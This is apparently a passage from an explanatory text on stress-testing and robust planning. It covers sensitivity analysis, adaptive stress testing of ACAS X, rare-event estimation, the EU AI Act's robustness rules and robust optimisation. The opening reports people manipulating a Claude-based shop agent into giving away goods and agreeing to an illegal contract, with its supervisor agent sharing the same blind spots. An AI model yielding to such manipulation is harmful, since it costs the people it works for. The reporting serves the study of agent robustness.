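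Anthropic also notes that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, unsurprisingly, since both ran on the same underlying model. Their failures therefore had a common cause. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad deals, only 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, but the second checker adds nothing if they miss the same deals. When an engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for the following January, both agents were ready to agree, and a member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

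Anthropic's reports don't include the number of failed manipulation attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The staff also had months to experiment and risked nothing if a trick failed, but some customers of an ordinary shop would have more to gain.

Anthropic later gave the agent to Wall Street Journal reporters to test it in a hostile setting that the company didn't control. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. They tried the set-ups from both phases, so the results don't reflect only the improved version.

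Andon Labs has since run a higher-stakes project at a San Francisco shop, described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company gave another Claude-based agent \$100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. The founders say they monitor every interaction, which should let them count failed attempts at manipulation as well as successful ones.

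## Stress tests and sensitivity analysis

A company can find many of an agent's weaknesses before deployment by using the planner's own model or a simulator, which is less expensive than letting customers try to fool the agent in a working shop. The least demanding checks measure how far one input can change before a different plan becomes best. Broader checks vary all the inputs together, and the most demanding ones search for conditions that cause failure.

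### How far one number can move

Suppose the hospital's cheapest supplier can offer only 60 units. The best plan is to buy those 60 at 10 each and the other 40 from the second supplier at 10.5 each, for a total of 1,020. Linear-programming solvers also output two other sets of figures with such a plan.

One set consists of shadow prices, each of which is the change in the best achievable cost when a constraint's limit moves by one unit. If the hospital needed one more unit, it would buy it from the second supplier, so the shadow price of the need is 10.5. One more unit of capacity at the first supplier would replace a unit from the second and save 0.5. These figures hold only within a range. Above 160 units, for instance, the second supplier runs out and each extra unit costs 11. A constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero, so a nonzero shadow price means the plan has no slack in that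 constraint.

The other set gives the range of each price over which the plan stays optimal. The first supplier's price can rise to 10.5, and the second's can be anywhere between 10 and 11. But each range holds only if the other price stays fixed. If the first price rises to 10.4 and the second falls to 10.2, both are still within their ranges, yet the best plan is now to buy all 100 units from the second supplier.

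In that case the old plan costs 1,032 and the new one 1,020, so keeping the old plan does little harm. The solver's ranges show when the hospital would choose a different plan, but not how much it would lose by keeping the old one.

### Varying everything at once

Many analysts test a larger model in the same way, by changing one input and holding the others at their usual values. According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, by Saltelli and Annoni (2010), this is the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature. It can miss an input's effect completely. Suppose the hospital has a main supplier and a backup, each independently fails 5% of the time, and a shortage occurs only if both fail. If only one supplier fails on an otherwise normal day, there is no shortage, so neither supplier appears to matter.

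Sobol indices avoid this by varying all the inputs together and dividing up the variance of the result. For a result $Y$ and an input $X_i$, with $X_{-i}$ for all the other inputs, the two main indices are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the planner learned the value of $X_i$. The total index $T_i$ is the share that would remain if the planner learned every input except $X_i$. For each of the hospital's two suppliers, $S_i$ is about 5% and $T_i$ about 95%. A low $S_i$ with a high $T_i$ means that the input matters almost entirely in combination with others.

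Saltelli and Annoni's argument against changing one input at a time is geometric. Scale every input to run from −1 to 1, with its usual value at 0, so that the possible combinations fill a box. Every test that moves a single input stays within a distance of 1 from the centre, so all the tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With $k$ inputs, the ball's share of the box's volume is

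$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Saltelli (2016) concludes that with ten inputs the usual method leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and compares this to total blindness about what the model does.

That comparison is fair for models in which inputs interact. If the result is a sum of separate effects, changing one input at a time reveals all of them. But an analyst who has only changed one input at a time can't tell which kind of model it is. Xu and colleagues' agent tests have the same gap, because they altered one input per run and so couldn't show what happens when, say, a missing number coincides with a faulty tool description.

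A standard way of estimating Sobol indices takes $N(k+2)$ runs of the model, which is 12,000 runs for $k$ = 10 inputs and $N$ = 1,000. Because the indices measure each input's contribution to variance, an input that matters only in a one-in-a-million disaster scores very low. The analyst also has to choose the range of each input and decide whether the inputs vary together. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities* examines water users in the Colorado River basin under four sets of such assumptions, and warns that treating the inputs as uniform and independent could change which inputs look most important and which policies look most robust.

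### Describing the futures in which a plan fails

Often nobody can give credible probabilities for the inputs. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, doesn't need them at the start. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of futures and record where it meets its goals. They then look for a short description of the futures in which it fails, a step called scenario discovery. Finally, they revise the plan and test it again.

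A common algorithm for scenario discovery begins with a box that contains every future. It trims a thin slice from the side where doing so most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats. Suppose a plan fails in 1,000 of 10,000 futures, and the trimmed box holds 900 futures, 720 of them failures. The box has a coverage of 72% (the share of all failures it captures) and a density of 80% (the share of its futures that are failures). Further trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analyst has to choose where to stop.

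The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to study the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. They combined different river flows, demand levels and operating rules into 23,508 futures running to 2060, and simulated the existing management of the river in each. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

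The existing plan was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow at Lee Ferry was below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with flows averaging below 13 million. Conditions like these had already occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, the plan was vulnerable even when rainfall was slightly above the historical average, because every projection was at least 2°F warmer.

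Two flow figures are much more useful to a water manager than a list of thousands of failed simulations, because the manager can monitor them. But they can't be used to estimate how likely failure is, because the 23,508 futures were not drawn from a forecast and the share that fail is therefore not a probability. The study also tested four packages of conservation and supply measures. In futures with declining supply, the two most effective packages cost between \$5.5 billion and \$7.5 billion a year, and in many plausible futures none of the four was enough.

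### Searching for the most likely failure

Simulating thousands of random futures can find failures when they are fairly common, but in a mature safety system they are so rare that the simulations may contain none. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead uses planning methods to search for failures. The search algorithm chooses the disturbances and is rewarded when the system fails.

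An unrestricted search over disturbances will find useless failures, such as a crash that no planner could avoid because an oncoming car swerved into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If $x_t$ is what the pilots do at second $t$ and $s_t$ the situation at that moment, the score of a simulated encounter is

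$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if it ends in a near-collision,} \\ -d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The logarithms penalise unlikely behaviour by the pilots. The bonus $R$ has to be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than an ordinary safe flight. The miss distance $d$ guides the search before it has found any failure, because passing 800 feet apart scores better than passing 3,000 feet apart.

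The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible sequences by trying them out:

1. The simulator places two aircraft at fixed starting positions and speeds.
2. For each second of flight, the search picks a seed, a number that determines the random part of what the pilots do. The simulator advances one second and reports how likely those actions were.
3. At a point it has visited before, the search usually reuses the seed with the highest average score, after adding a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried. It introduces a new seed only if it has tried fewer than $0.5N^{0.85}$ there, where $N$ is the number of visits. After 100 visits, that allows about 25 seeds.
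4. When it reaches a sequence it hasn't tried before, it completes the encounter with random seeds.
5. It scores the encounter, updates the averages for the seeds it used, and keeps the best encounter so far.

After 2,000 repetitions, the search returns the best encounter. It uses seeds because the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and Lee and colleagues couldn't read its internal state. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the encounter from the start.

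The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while ordinary random simulation of such encounters found none in the same computing time. In one example, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb straight towards it.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of them, ACAS X issued all three pilots the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs and could receive conflicting messages. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds faults engineers consider real.

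Many of the other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the one instructed. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their pilot model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early warnings that real pilots receive. The search estimates how likely a failure is using only the probabilities in its model.

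The 18% is also not a failure rate, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then picked the worst behaviour it could find. In a separate set of nearly 6 million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS from the same seeds to search for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Comparing the number of starting positions is better because failures from the same start are often variations on each other. A company could use this kind of search to check whether a retrained planner has new faults, even if its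 average score has improved.

### From aircraft to trucks and language models

Later work improved the search and applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures and did so more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

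Most earlier tests of self-driving software used simple academic planners. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulated scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. Adaptive stress testing and a method based on a diffusion model both found rare failures that random testing missed. The study then looked for patterns in the noise that caused these failures, so that engineers could trace them to the perception system instead of fixing them one at a time.

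Testers can also limit a search to situations that a good driver would survive. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft formal descriptions of dangerous behaviour by another car, then builds scenarios from them in which the danger is avoidable. The table shows how often two learned planners caused a collision or left the drivable area in the original scenes and in the dangerous versions. CommonRoad is a public collection of driving scenarios.

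| Planner | Scenarios | Original scenes | Dangerous versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 4% | 18% |
| Diffusion Planner | Other car brakes | 2% | 15% |
| Flow Planner | Other car brakes | 9% | 58% |

The braking scenarios only required a planner to brake when the danger became visible, so Flow Planner's 58% result is evidence of a specific fault. A high failure rate in unavoidable crashes would provide no information about the planner.

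The same approach works on the components of a planner. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for valid inputs on which a fixed world model predicts the future badly, then checks whether the error persists with other random seeds and slightly different inputs. This could expose faults like the one in Tian and colleagues' Wall model, which the usual validation error didn't reveal. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to find questions that a language model gets wrong, concentrating on areas where failures recur. It needs a verified answer to each question, which may not exist for an open-ended task such as running a shop.

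### Estimating rare failure rates

A company deciding whether to deploy a planner usually wants to know how often it will fail, which a search for the worst case can't tell it. Importance sampling estimates this by making failures common in the simulation and then correcting for having done so. If $p$ is the real distribution of conditions and $q$ the one used in the simulation, the estimated failure rate after $n$ runs is

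$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose gusts follow a bell curve and a delivery drone crashes when a gust from the left exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 flights. An engineer who samples gusts at their natural frequency needs about 3.2 million runs for an estimate that is typically within 10% of the truth. If the engineer instead centres the simulated gusts on four standard deviations, about half the runs crash. The engineer then gives each crash a small weight to correct for oversampling strong gusts, and needs only about 450 runs for the same accuracy.

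Suppose the drone also crashes in equally strong gusts from the right. The true crash rate doubles, but the estimate almost certainly stays the same, because a strong gust from the right is eight standard deviations from the new centre and will almost never be sampled. If one were sampled, its weight would be about 26 billion and would ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often a language model fails on a given prompt, calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to notice because the engineer sees many crashes and a stable estimate.

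Some of these estimates have mathematical guarantees. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), for example, proposes an estimator with limits on its error after a finite number of samples. But any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the weights, and an engineer who doesn't know where the failures are may not be able to check those assumptions.

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, such as coming within 10 metres of another car, then within 5, then within 1. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the one before, the failure has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per step, 6,000 runs would be about as accurate as 18.5 million ordinary ones. In practice, the method creates new samples by altering earlier ones, so they are not independent and it needs more runs for the same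 accuracy. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners already use similar methods and say that scenarios with many variables remain the main difficulty.

### What a passed test proves

If a planner passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is because a planner with failure rate $p$ passes all the tests with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ reaches about 0.1%. For $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. At a failure rate just under 0.1%, a planner that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still fail about ten times a day. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, the engineer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

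The tests must also be independent. If they cover 30 simulated days of 100 deliveries each, and the weather decides whether a whole day's deliveries succeed, the engineer has only 30 independent tests and the limit is 9.5%. If the developers fix each failure and rerun the same 3,000 tests until the planner passes them all, they have used the tests to choose the planner. The final score is too high for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse, and a fair estimate requires fresh tests.

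Even a correct upper limit on a planner's failure rate applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled, unless new conditions differ from them in a known way. For example, if the tests showed a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and no situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 1%. The tests set no limit on how often the planner fails in kinds of situations they left out.

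A count of passes also doesn't show how close the planner came to failing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looked for near misses in simulated drives that had ended without a failure. It found many, and small changes turned many of them into failures. Recording the smallest distance to another car in each test adds almost no work, and it would distinguish a planner that passes comfortably from one that passes by luck.

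A failed search for attacks supports a weaker conclusion than random tests that find no failures, because the attacker's choices don't follow a known distribution. Lee and colleagues say that when their search returns no near-collision, they can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. A failed search rules out only the attacks that the method could find with the computing power it had. For instance, KataGo's improved network beat the original adversary but often lost to a newly trained one. Random tests can't rule out the remaining attacks either, because in a plan with many inputs the worst error can do far more damage than a typical error of the same size.

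An engineer can measure how well the search finds faults by planting known ones in the planner. If the search finds 18 of 20, it probably finds most faults of that kind, and its failure to find any others is some evidence that there are none. It may still miss every fault of a kind that the engineer didn't think to plant.

### What European law will require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against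 false training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This could apply to a planner like the navigation app that retrained on traffic it had caused.

The article does not specify a maximum failure rate or a test. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A developer could therefore present 3,000 simulations without a failure, a search for failures, or both, and the word "appropriate" gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

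Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed it, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that this amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, for example as a safety component. The regulation gives as one reason for the delay the late preparation of technical standards, which are meant to show developers how to comply.

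Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software whose only purpose is to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. A planner that only chooses stock levels or cheaper delivery routes would therefore not be high-risk on that ground, even if its plans were brittle.

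## Planning for the worst case within stated limits

Robust optimisation builds protection into the planning problem itself, whereas a search for failures may show that a plan breaks but doesn't find a better one. The planner first states an uncertainty set, the range of input values for which the plan must work. The optimiser then looks for the best plan that satisfies every constraint at every value in the set. This protection applies whether a value in the set results from chance, a lasting change or an attack.

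### Turning endless constraints into one

Suppose a courier company has to send 100 parcels in one van. Each parcel is labelled 10 kg but could weigh up to 1 kg more or less. A planner who trusts the labels would choose a van that carries exactly 1,000 kg, and would overload it about half the time.

In general, the plan has to satisfy $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$. Here $x_j$ is the quantity of item $j$ (1 for each parcel on board), $a_j$ is its true weight and $b$ is the limit. Write the true weight as $\bar a_j + d_j z_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the labelled weight, $d_j$ is the largest possible error and $z_j$ is the actual error as a share of $d_j$. Requiring the constraint for every list of errors $z$ in a set $Z$ gives infinitely many constraints. But a plan that satisfies the hardest of them satisfies them all, so one is enough:

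$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \max_{z \in Z} \sum_j d_j x_j z_j \;\le\; b.$$

This is the robust counterpart of the original constraint. Its second term is a safety margin whose size depends on the shape of $Z$.

If $Z$ is a box, each $z_j$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the worst case every error reaches its limit in the harmful direction, so the margin is $\sum_j d_j |x_j|$. The courier needs a van that carries 1,100 kg.

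An ellipsoid requires $\sum_j z_j^2 \le \Omega^2$, so a few errors can be large only if the rest are small. The worst errors $z_j$ are proportional to $d_j x_j$, for the same reason that the worst perturbation of a linear score is proportional to its weights. The margin is $\Omega \sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2 x_j^2}$, or 30 kg when $\Omega = 3$.

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a third shape. Each $z_j$ stays between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to at most a budget of $\Gamma$, so at most $\Gamma$ of the coefficients can move fully. The margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest terms $d_j |x_j|$. With $\Gamma = 30$, the margin is 30 kg, so a van that carries 1,030 kg is enough.

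There are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ ways to pick 30 parcels out of 100, far too many for a solver to check. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this by letting the solver choose a threshold $\lambda \ge 0$ and using

$$\Gamma \lambda + \sum_j \max\left(d_j |x_j| - \lambda,\ 0\right)$$

as the margin. For any $\lambda$ this is at least the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest terms, and for the best $\lambda$ it equals that sum. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and $\Gamma = 2$. A threshold of 3 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, which is the correct 5 + 3. A threshold of 4 gives 9, which is safe but wasteful. The solver can search for $\lambda$ along with the plan, because linear constraints can express the whole formula.

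The box and the budget therefore keep a linear program linear, while the ellipsoid makes it a curved problem, which is harder to solve. This difference matters most when the plan consists of yes-or-no choices. But the ellipsoid gives a smaller margin when a few items account for most of the uncertainty. If 30 of the parcels could be wrong by a kilogram and the other 70 only by a gram, the margin would still be 30 kg with the budget, but about 16 kg with the ellipsoid.

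### What the budget guarantees

The 1,030 kg van carries its load safely whenever the errors add up to no more than 30 full deviations, however likely those errors are. This guarantee holds if a dishonest customer makes 30 parcels a kilogram heavier than their labels, but not if the customer does this to 31.

If the errors are random, the plan usually survives even when more than 30 parcels are wrong. Let $\eta_j$ be the random error in parcel $j$ as a share of its limit. The van is overloaded only if these errors add up to more than $\Gamma$. For any $\theta > 0$, the chance of that is at most the average of $e^{\theta \sum_j \eta_j}$ divided by $e^{\theta \Gamma}$, by Markov's inequality. If the $n$ errors are independent, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the average is at most $e^{n\theta^2/2}$. Choosing $\theta = \Gamma/n$ then gives

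$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; e^{-\Gamma^2 / 2n}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\Gamma = 30$, the limit is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%. An ellipsoid with $\Omega = 3$ has the same limit. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper formula, which gives about 0.18%. The sharper figure still describes the extreme case in which every parcel is a full kilogram too heavy or too light. If all errors up to a kilogram are equally likely, the true chance is roughly one in ten million.

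These percentages assume that errors are independent, and a common cause can make them meaningless. If the depot's scale reads half a kilogram too low, every parcel is half a kilogram heavier than its label and the load is 50 kg over. To deal with this, Bertsimas and Sim list the common causes and apply the budget to them instead of to the individual coefficients. When there are few causes, their effects are less likely to cancel out. If five independent sources of error affect a constraint, the planner has to guard against all five reaching their worst values at once to bring the upper bound on the chance of a violation below 1%.

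### The protected supplier order

The hospital's nominal plan buys all 100 units from the cheapest of its five suppliers, whose prices run from 10 to 12 in steps of 0.5. Let $z_i$ be the share of its order that supplier $i$ fails to deliver, and let these shares add up to at most $\Gamma$. The requirement becomes

$$\sum_i x_i - (\text{the } \Gamma \text{ largest orders}) \;\ge\; 100.$$

The cheapest plan that survives the loss of any one supplier is to buy 25 units from each. The five prices add up to 55, so this costs 25 × 55 = 1,375. Shifting the order towards the cheaper suppliers doesn't help, because a larger order from one supplier is also a larger possible loss. Buying 26 from each of the first four and 22 from the fifth would cost 1,382, and leaving out the fifth would cost 1,433.

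The table shows the protected plan for each number of losses. Its last two columns give the chance of a shortage if each supplier fails 5% of the time, first with independent failures and then with the shared port described earlier, which closes for 2% of orders.

| Losses survived | Units from each supplier | Cost | Shortage, independent failures | Shortage, shared port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal plan) | 100 from the cheapest | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
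| Any one | 25 | 1,375 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Any two | 33.3 | 1,833 | 0.12% | 2.03% |
| Any three | 50 | 2,750 | 0.003% | 2.00% |
| Any four | 100 | 5,500 | 0.00003% | 2.00% |

A box would allow all five suppliers to fail at once, and no plan works in that case. The exponential limit doesn't apply either, because it assumes symmetric errors, and suppliers can deliver less than the order but not more. The percentages in the table come from counting the combinations of failures directly.

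The protected plan is also at a corner of a new set of allowed plans. If one supplier fails, the other four deliver exactly the 100 units the hospital needs. A 1% shortfall in any of those deliveries would leave the hospital short, because the plan protects only against the stated losses.

### When protection is worth its price

Bertsimas and Sim use the term "price of robustness" for the predicted value that a plan gives up for protection. It is 37.5% for the hospital's first protected plan, but it can be much lower. In one of their tests, the planner chose the most valuable load from 200 items whose weights could each be wrong by 10%. Guarding against every error at once lowered the load's value by 5.5%. A budget of about 37 errors lowered it by 1.5% and kept the chance of overloading below 0.6%.

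The courier needs only a small margin for protection because many independent errors mostly cancel. For the same 1.1% limit, the margin is 3% of the load with 100 parcels and 0.3% with 10,000. The hospital has five suppliers, each of which delivers everything or nothing.

The industrial problem PILOT4, which produced the most extreme violation in the NETLIB study, falls in between. With errors of 2%, full protection worsened its objective by 7.1%. Accepting a 2.3% chance of violating a constraint reduced this only to 6.9%, because no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, too few for their errors to cancel out much.

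A set that is too large can also produce a worse plan. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an investor chooses among 300 assets, and the more promising ones are riskier. With a box-shaped set, the best plan puts everything into a savings account that pays 4%. With an ellipsoidal set, the best plan spreads the money across assets, and this portfolio earned between 57% and 82% in 10,000 simulations. Those returns are unrealistic because the simulated assets move independently, whereas real ones often fall together.

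Bertsimas and Sim found a similar jump with 150 shares. At $\Gamma = 40$ the plan spread the money across all of them, but at 45 it put everything into the safest one. The standard deviation of the return nearly doubled, while the worst simulated return barely changed. If almost everything may go wrong at once, spreading the money does not improve the worst case that the optimiser plans for.

Whether the hospital should pay 375 for protection depends on the harm a shortage would do. If suppliers fail independently, the nominal plan leaves it 5 units short on average and the first protected plan leaves it 0.6 short, so it pays about 85 for each unit of shortage it avoids. That is a low price for a drug that patients can't do without, but too high for printer paper. Guarding against a second loss costs another 458 and avoids only another 0.55 units of shortage, at about 830 per unit.

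These figures overstate the price if the goods can be stored. When no supplier fails, the hospital has 25 units left over, and using them to reduce its next order would save about 190 on average. That lowers the price of avoiding one missing unit from 85 to about 41. A hospital that could place a second order after a failure would need less protection.

Sometimes protection costs nothing on average, as with the drug company's switch to a more reliable raw material.

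### When the probabilities are uncertain

The hospital's calculation assumes that the 5% failure rate is right, but a company usually has only a limited record to estimate it from. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in the probabilities themselves. It chooses the plan $x$ with the lowest average cost under the worst distribution $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the recorded data $\hat P$:

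$$\min_x \; \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{dist}(Q, \hat P) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\text{cost}(x, \xi)\right],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the uncertain inputs. If $r$ is zero the planner trusts the record completely, and a larger $r$ makes it more cautious.

One way to measure the distance between two distributions is by the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the hospital starts from independent 5% failures and lets an imaginary opponent move 3% of the probability. The opponent does the most harm by moving it from cases with no shortage to the case in which all five suppliers fail, which raises the average shortage under the first protected plan from 0.6 units to 3.6. The shared port would raise the average to only 2.2 units, so the hospital would have allowed for that much harm without knowing about the port.

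Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn developed an influential version in 2018 that uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability moves and how far. The opponent can shift recorded values a little, producing conditions not seen before. If a plan's cost changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in demand, and $r$ is 5 units, its worst-case average cost is at most 10 higher than its average cost on the records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that many such problems reduce to finite convex programs that standard solvers can handle.

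This approach also offers some protection against the optimiser's curse. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, considers planners that use historical frequencies to choose a plan. If the set of distributions has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true one, the chosen plan has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its worst-case estimate.

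The set of distributions the planner guards against has to contain the true one, whichever plan it picks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that a 95% guarantee for each plan separately isn't enough, because the planner uses the same data to choose the plan and to judge it.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, is another compromise between the average and the worst case. The hospital's nominal plan and the plan that buys 20 units from each supplier have the same average shortage, but in the worst 5% of cases the nominal plan is 100 units short and the spread plan about 30. Buying 25 from each supplier reduces that shortage to 12. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Gen-DFL* that the measure approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero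 and equals the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 1.

A planner can compute it with almost the same formula as Bertsimas and Sim's margin:

$$\min_t \; \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - t,\ 0)\right] \right\},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $t$ plays the part of the threshold $\lambda$. The budget adds up the largest few errors in one constraint, while conditional value at risk averages the largest few losses across many simulated futures.

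Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, is also the worst average loss over all distributions that make each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the model does. With $\alpha$ = 5%, a plan that minimises CVaR allows for any disaster being up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts, but not for a disaster to which the model gives zero probability.

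### Robust policies and the rectangularity assumption

Unlike a single purchase order, controlling a robot or managing inventory requires a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is an introduction to the version in which the planner knows only that those probabilities lie within a given set, and seeks the policy with the highest worst-case total reward.

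*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without some restriction on the set, even approximating the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every large problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports a similar result for finding the best policy.

The usual restriction is rectangularity. It lets an imaginary opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for every state and action, so that a bad choice in one place doesn't use up anything elsewhere. The best worst-case value $V(s)$ of each state then satisfies

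$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma < 1$ discounts the future. The solver starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state and puts the results back in. Each pass reduces the largest possible remaining error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the values settle.

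Rectangular sets are convenient, but they make the planner too cautious. Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross ten aisles, with an estimated 1% chance of getting stuck in each, and the true figure for any aisle could be as high as 5%. A rectangular set allows all ten to be 5% at once, so the worst-case chance of getting through is 60%. If there is good reason to think that at most one estimate is that wrong, the worst case is 87%. If another route works 80% of the time, the robot would take it in the first case but cross the aisles in the second.

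*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a single error budget for the whole model as an example of a non-rectangular set. Such a set represents the robot planner's uncertainty more closely, but the simple calculation above no longer works.

The restriction can also prevent the model from representing facts that the planner knows for certain. Suppose exactly one of two corridors is blocked, but the robot doesn't know which. A small model in Grand-Clément's notes has this structure. A robot that chooses a corridor by tossing a coin gets through half the time. But if the opponent chooses separately for each action, it can block both corridors, so the robot appears to have no chance of getting through.

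A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, fixes this example. The opponent must make a single choice that covers all the actions available in a state, and Grand-Clément shows that the calculation remains efficient. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random, as the coin-tossing robot does, which can be hard to justify in fields such as medicine. S-rectangularity doesn't help with the ten aisles, because they are different states and the opponent can still make every one of them bad.

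### Learning the set from data

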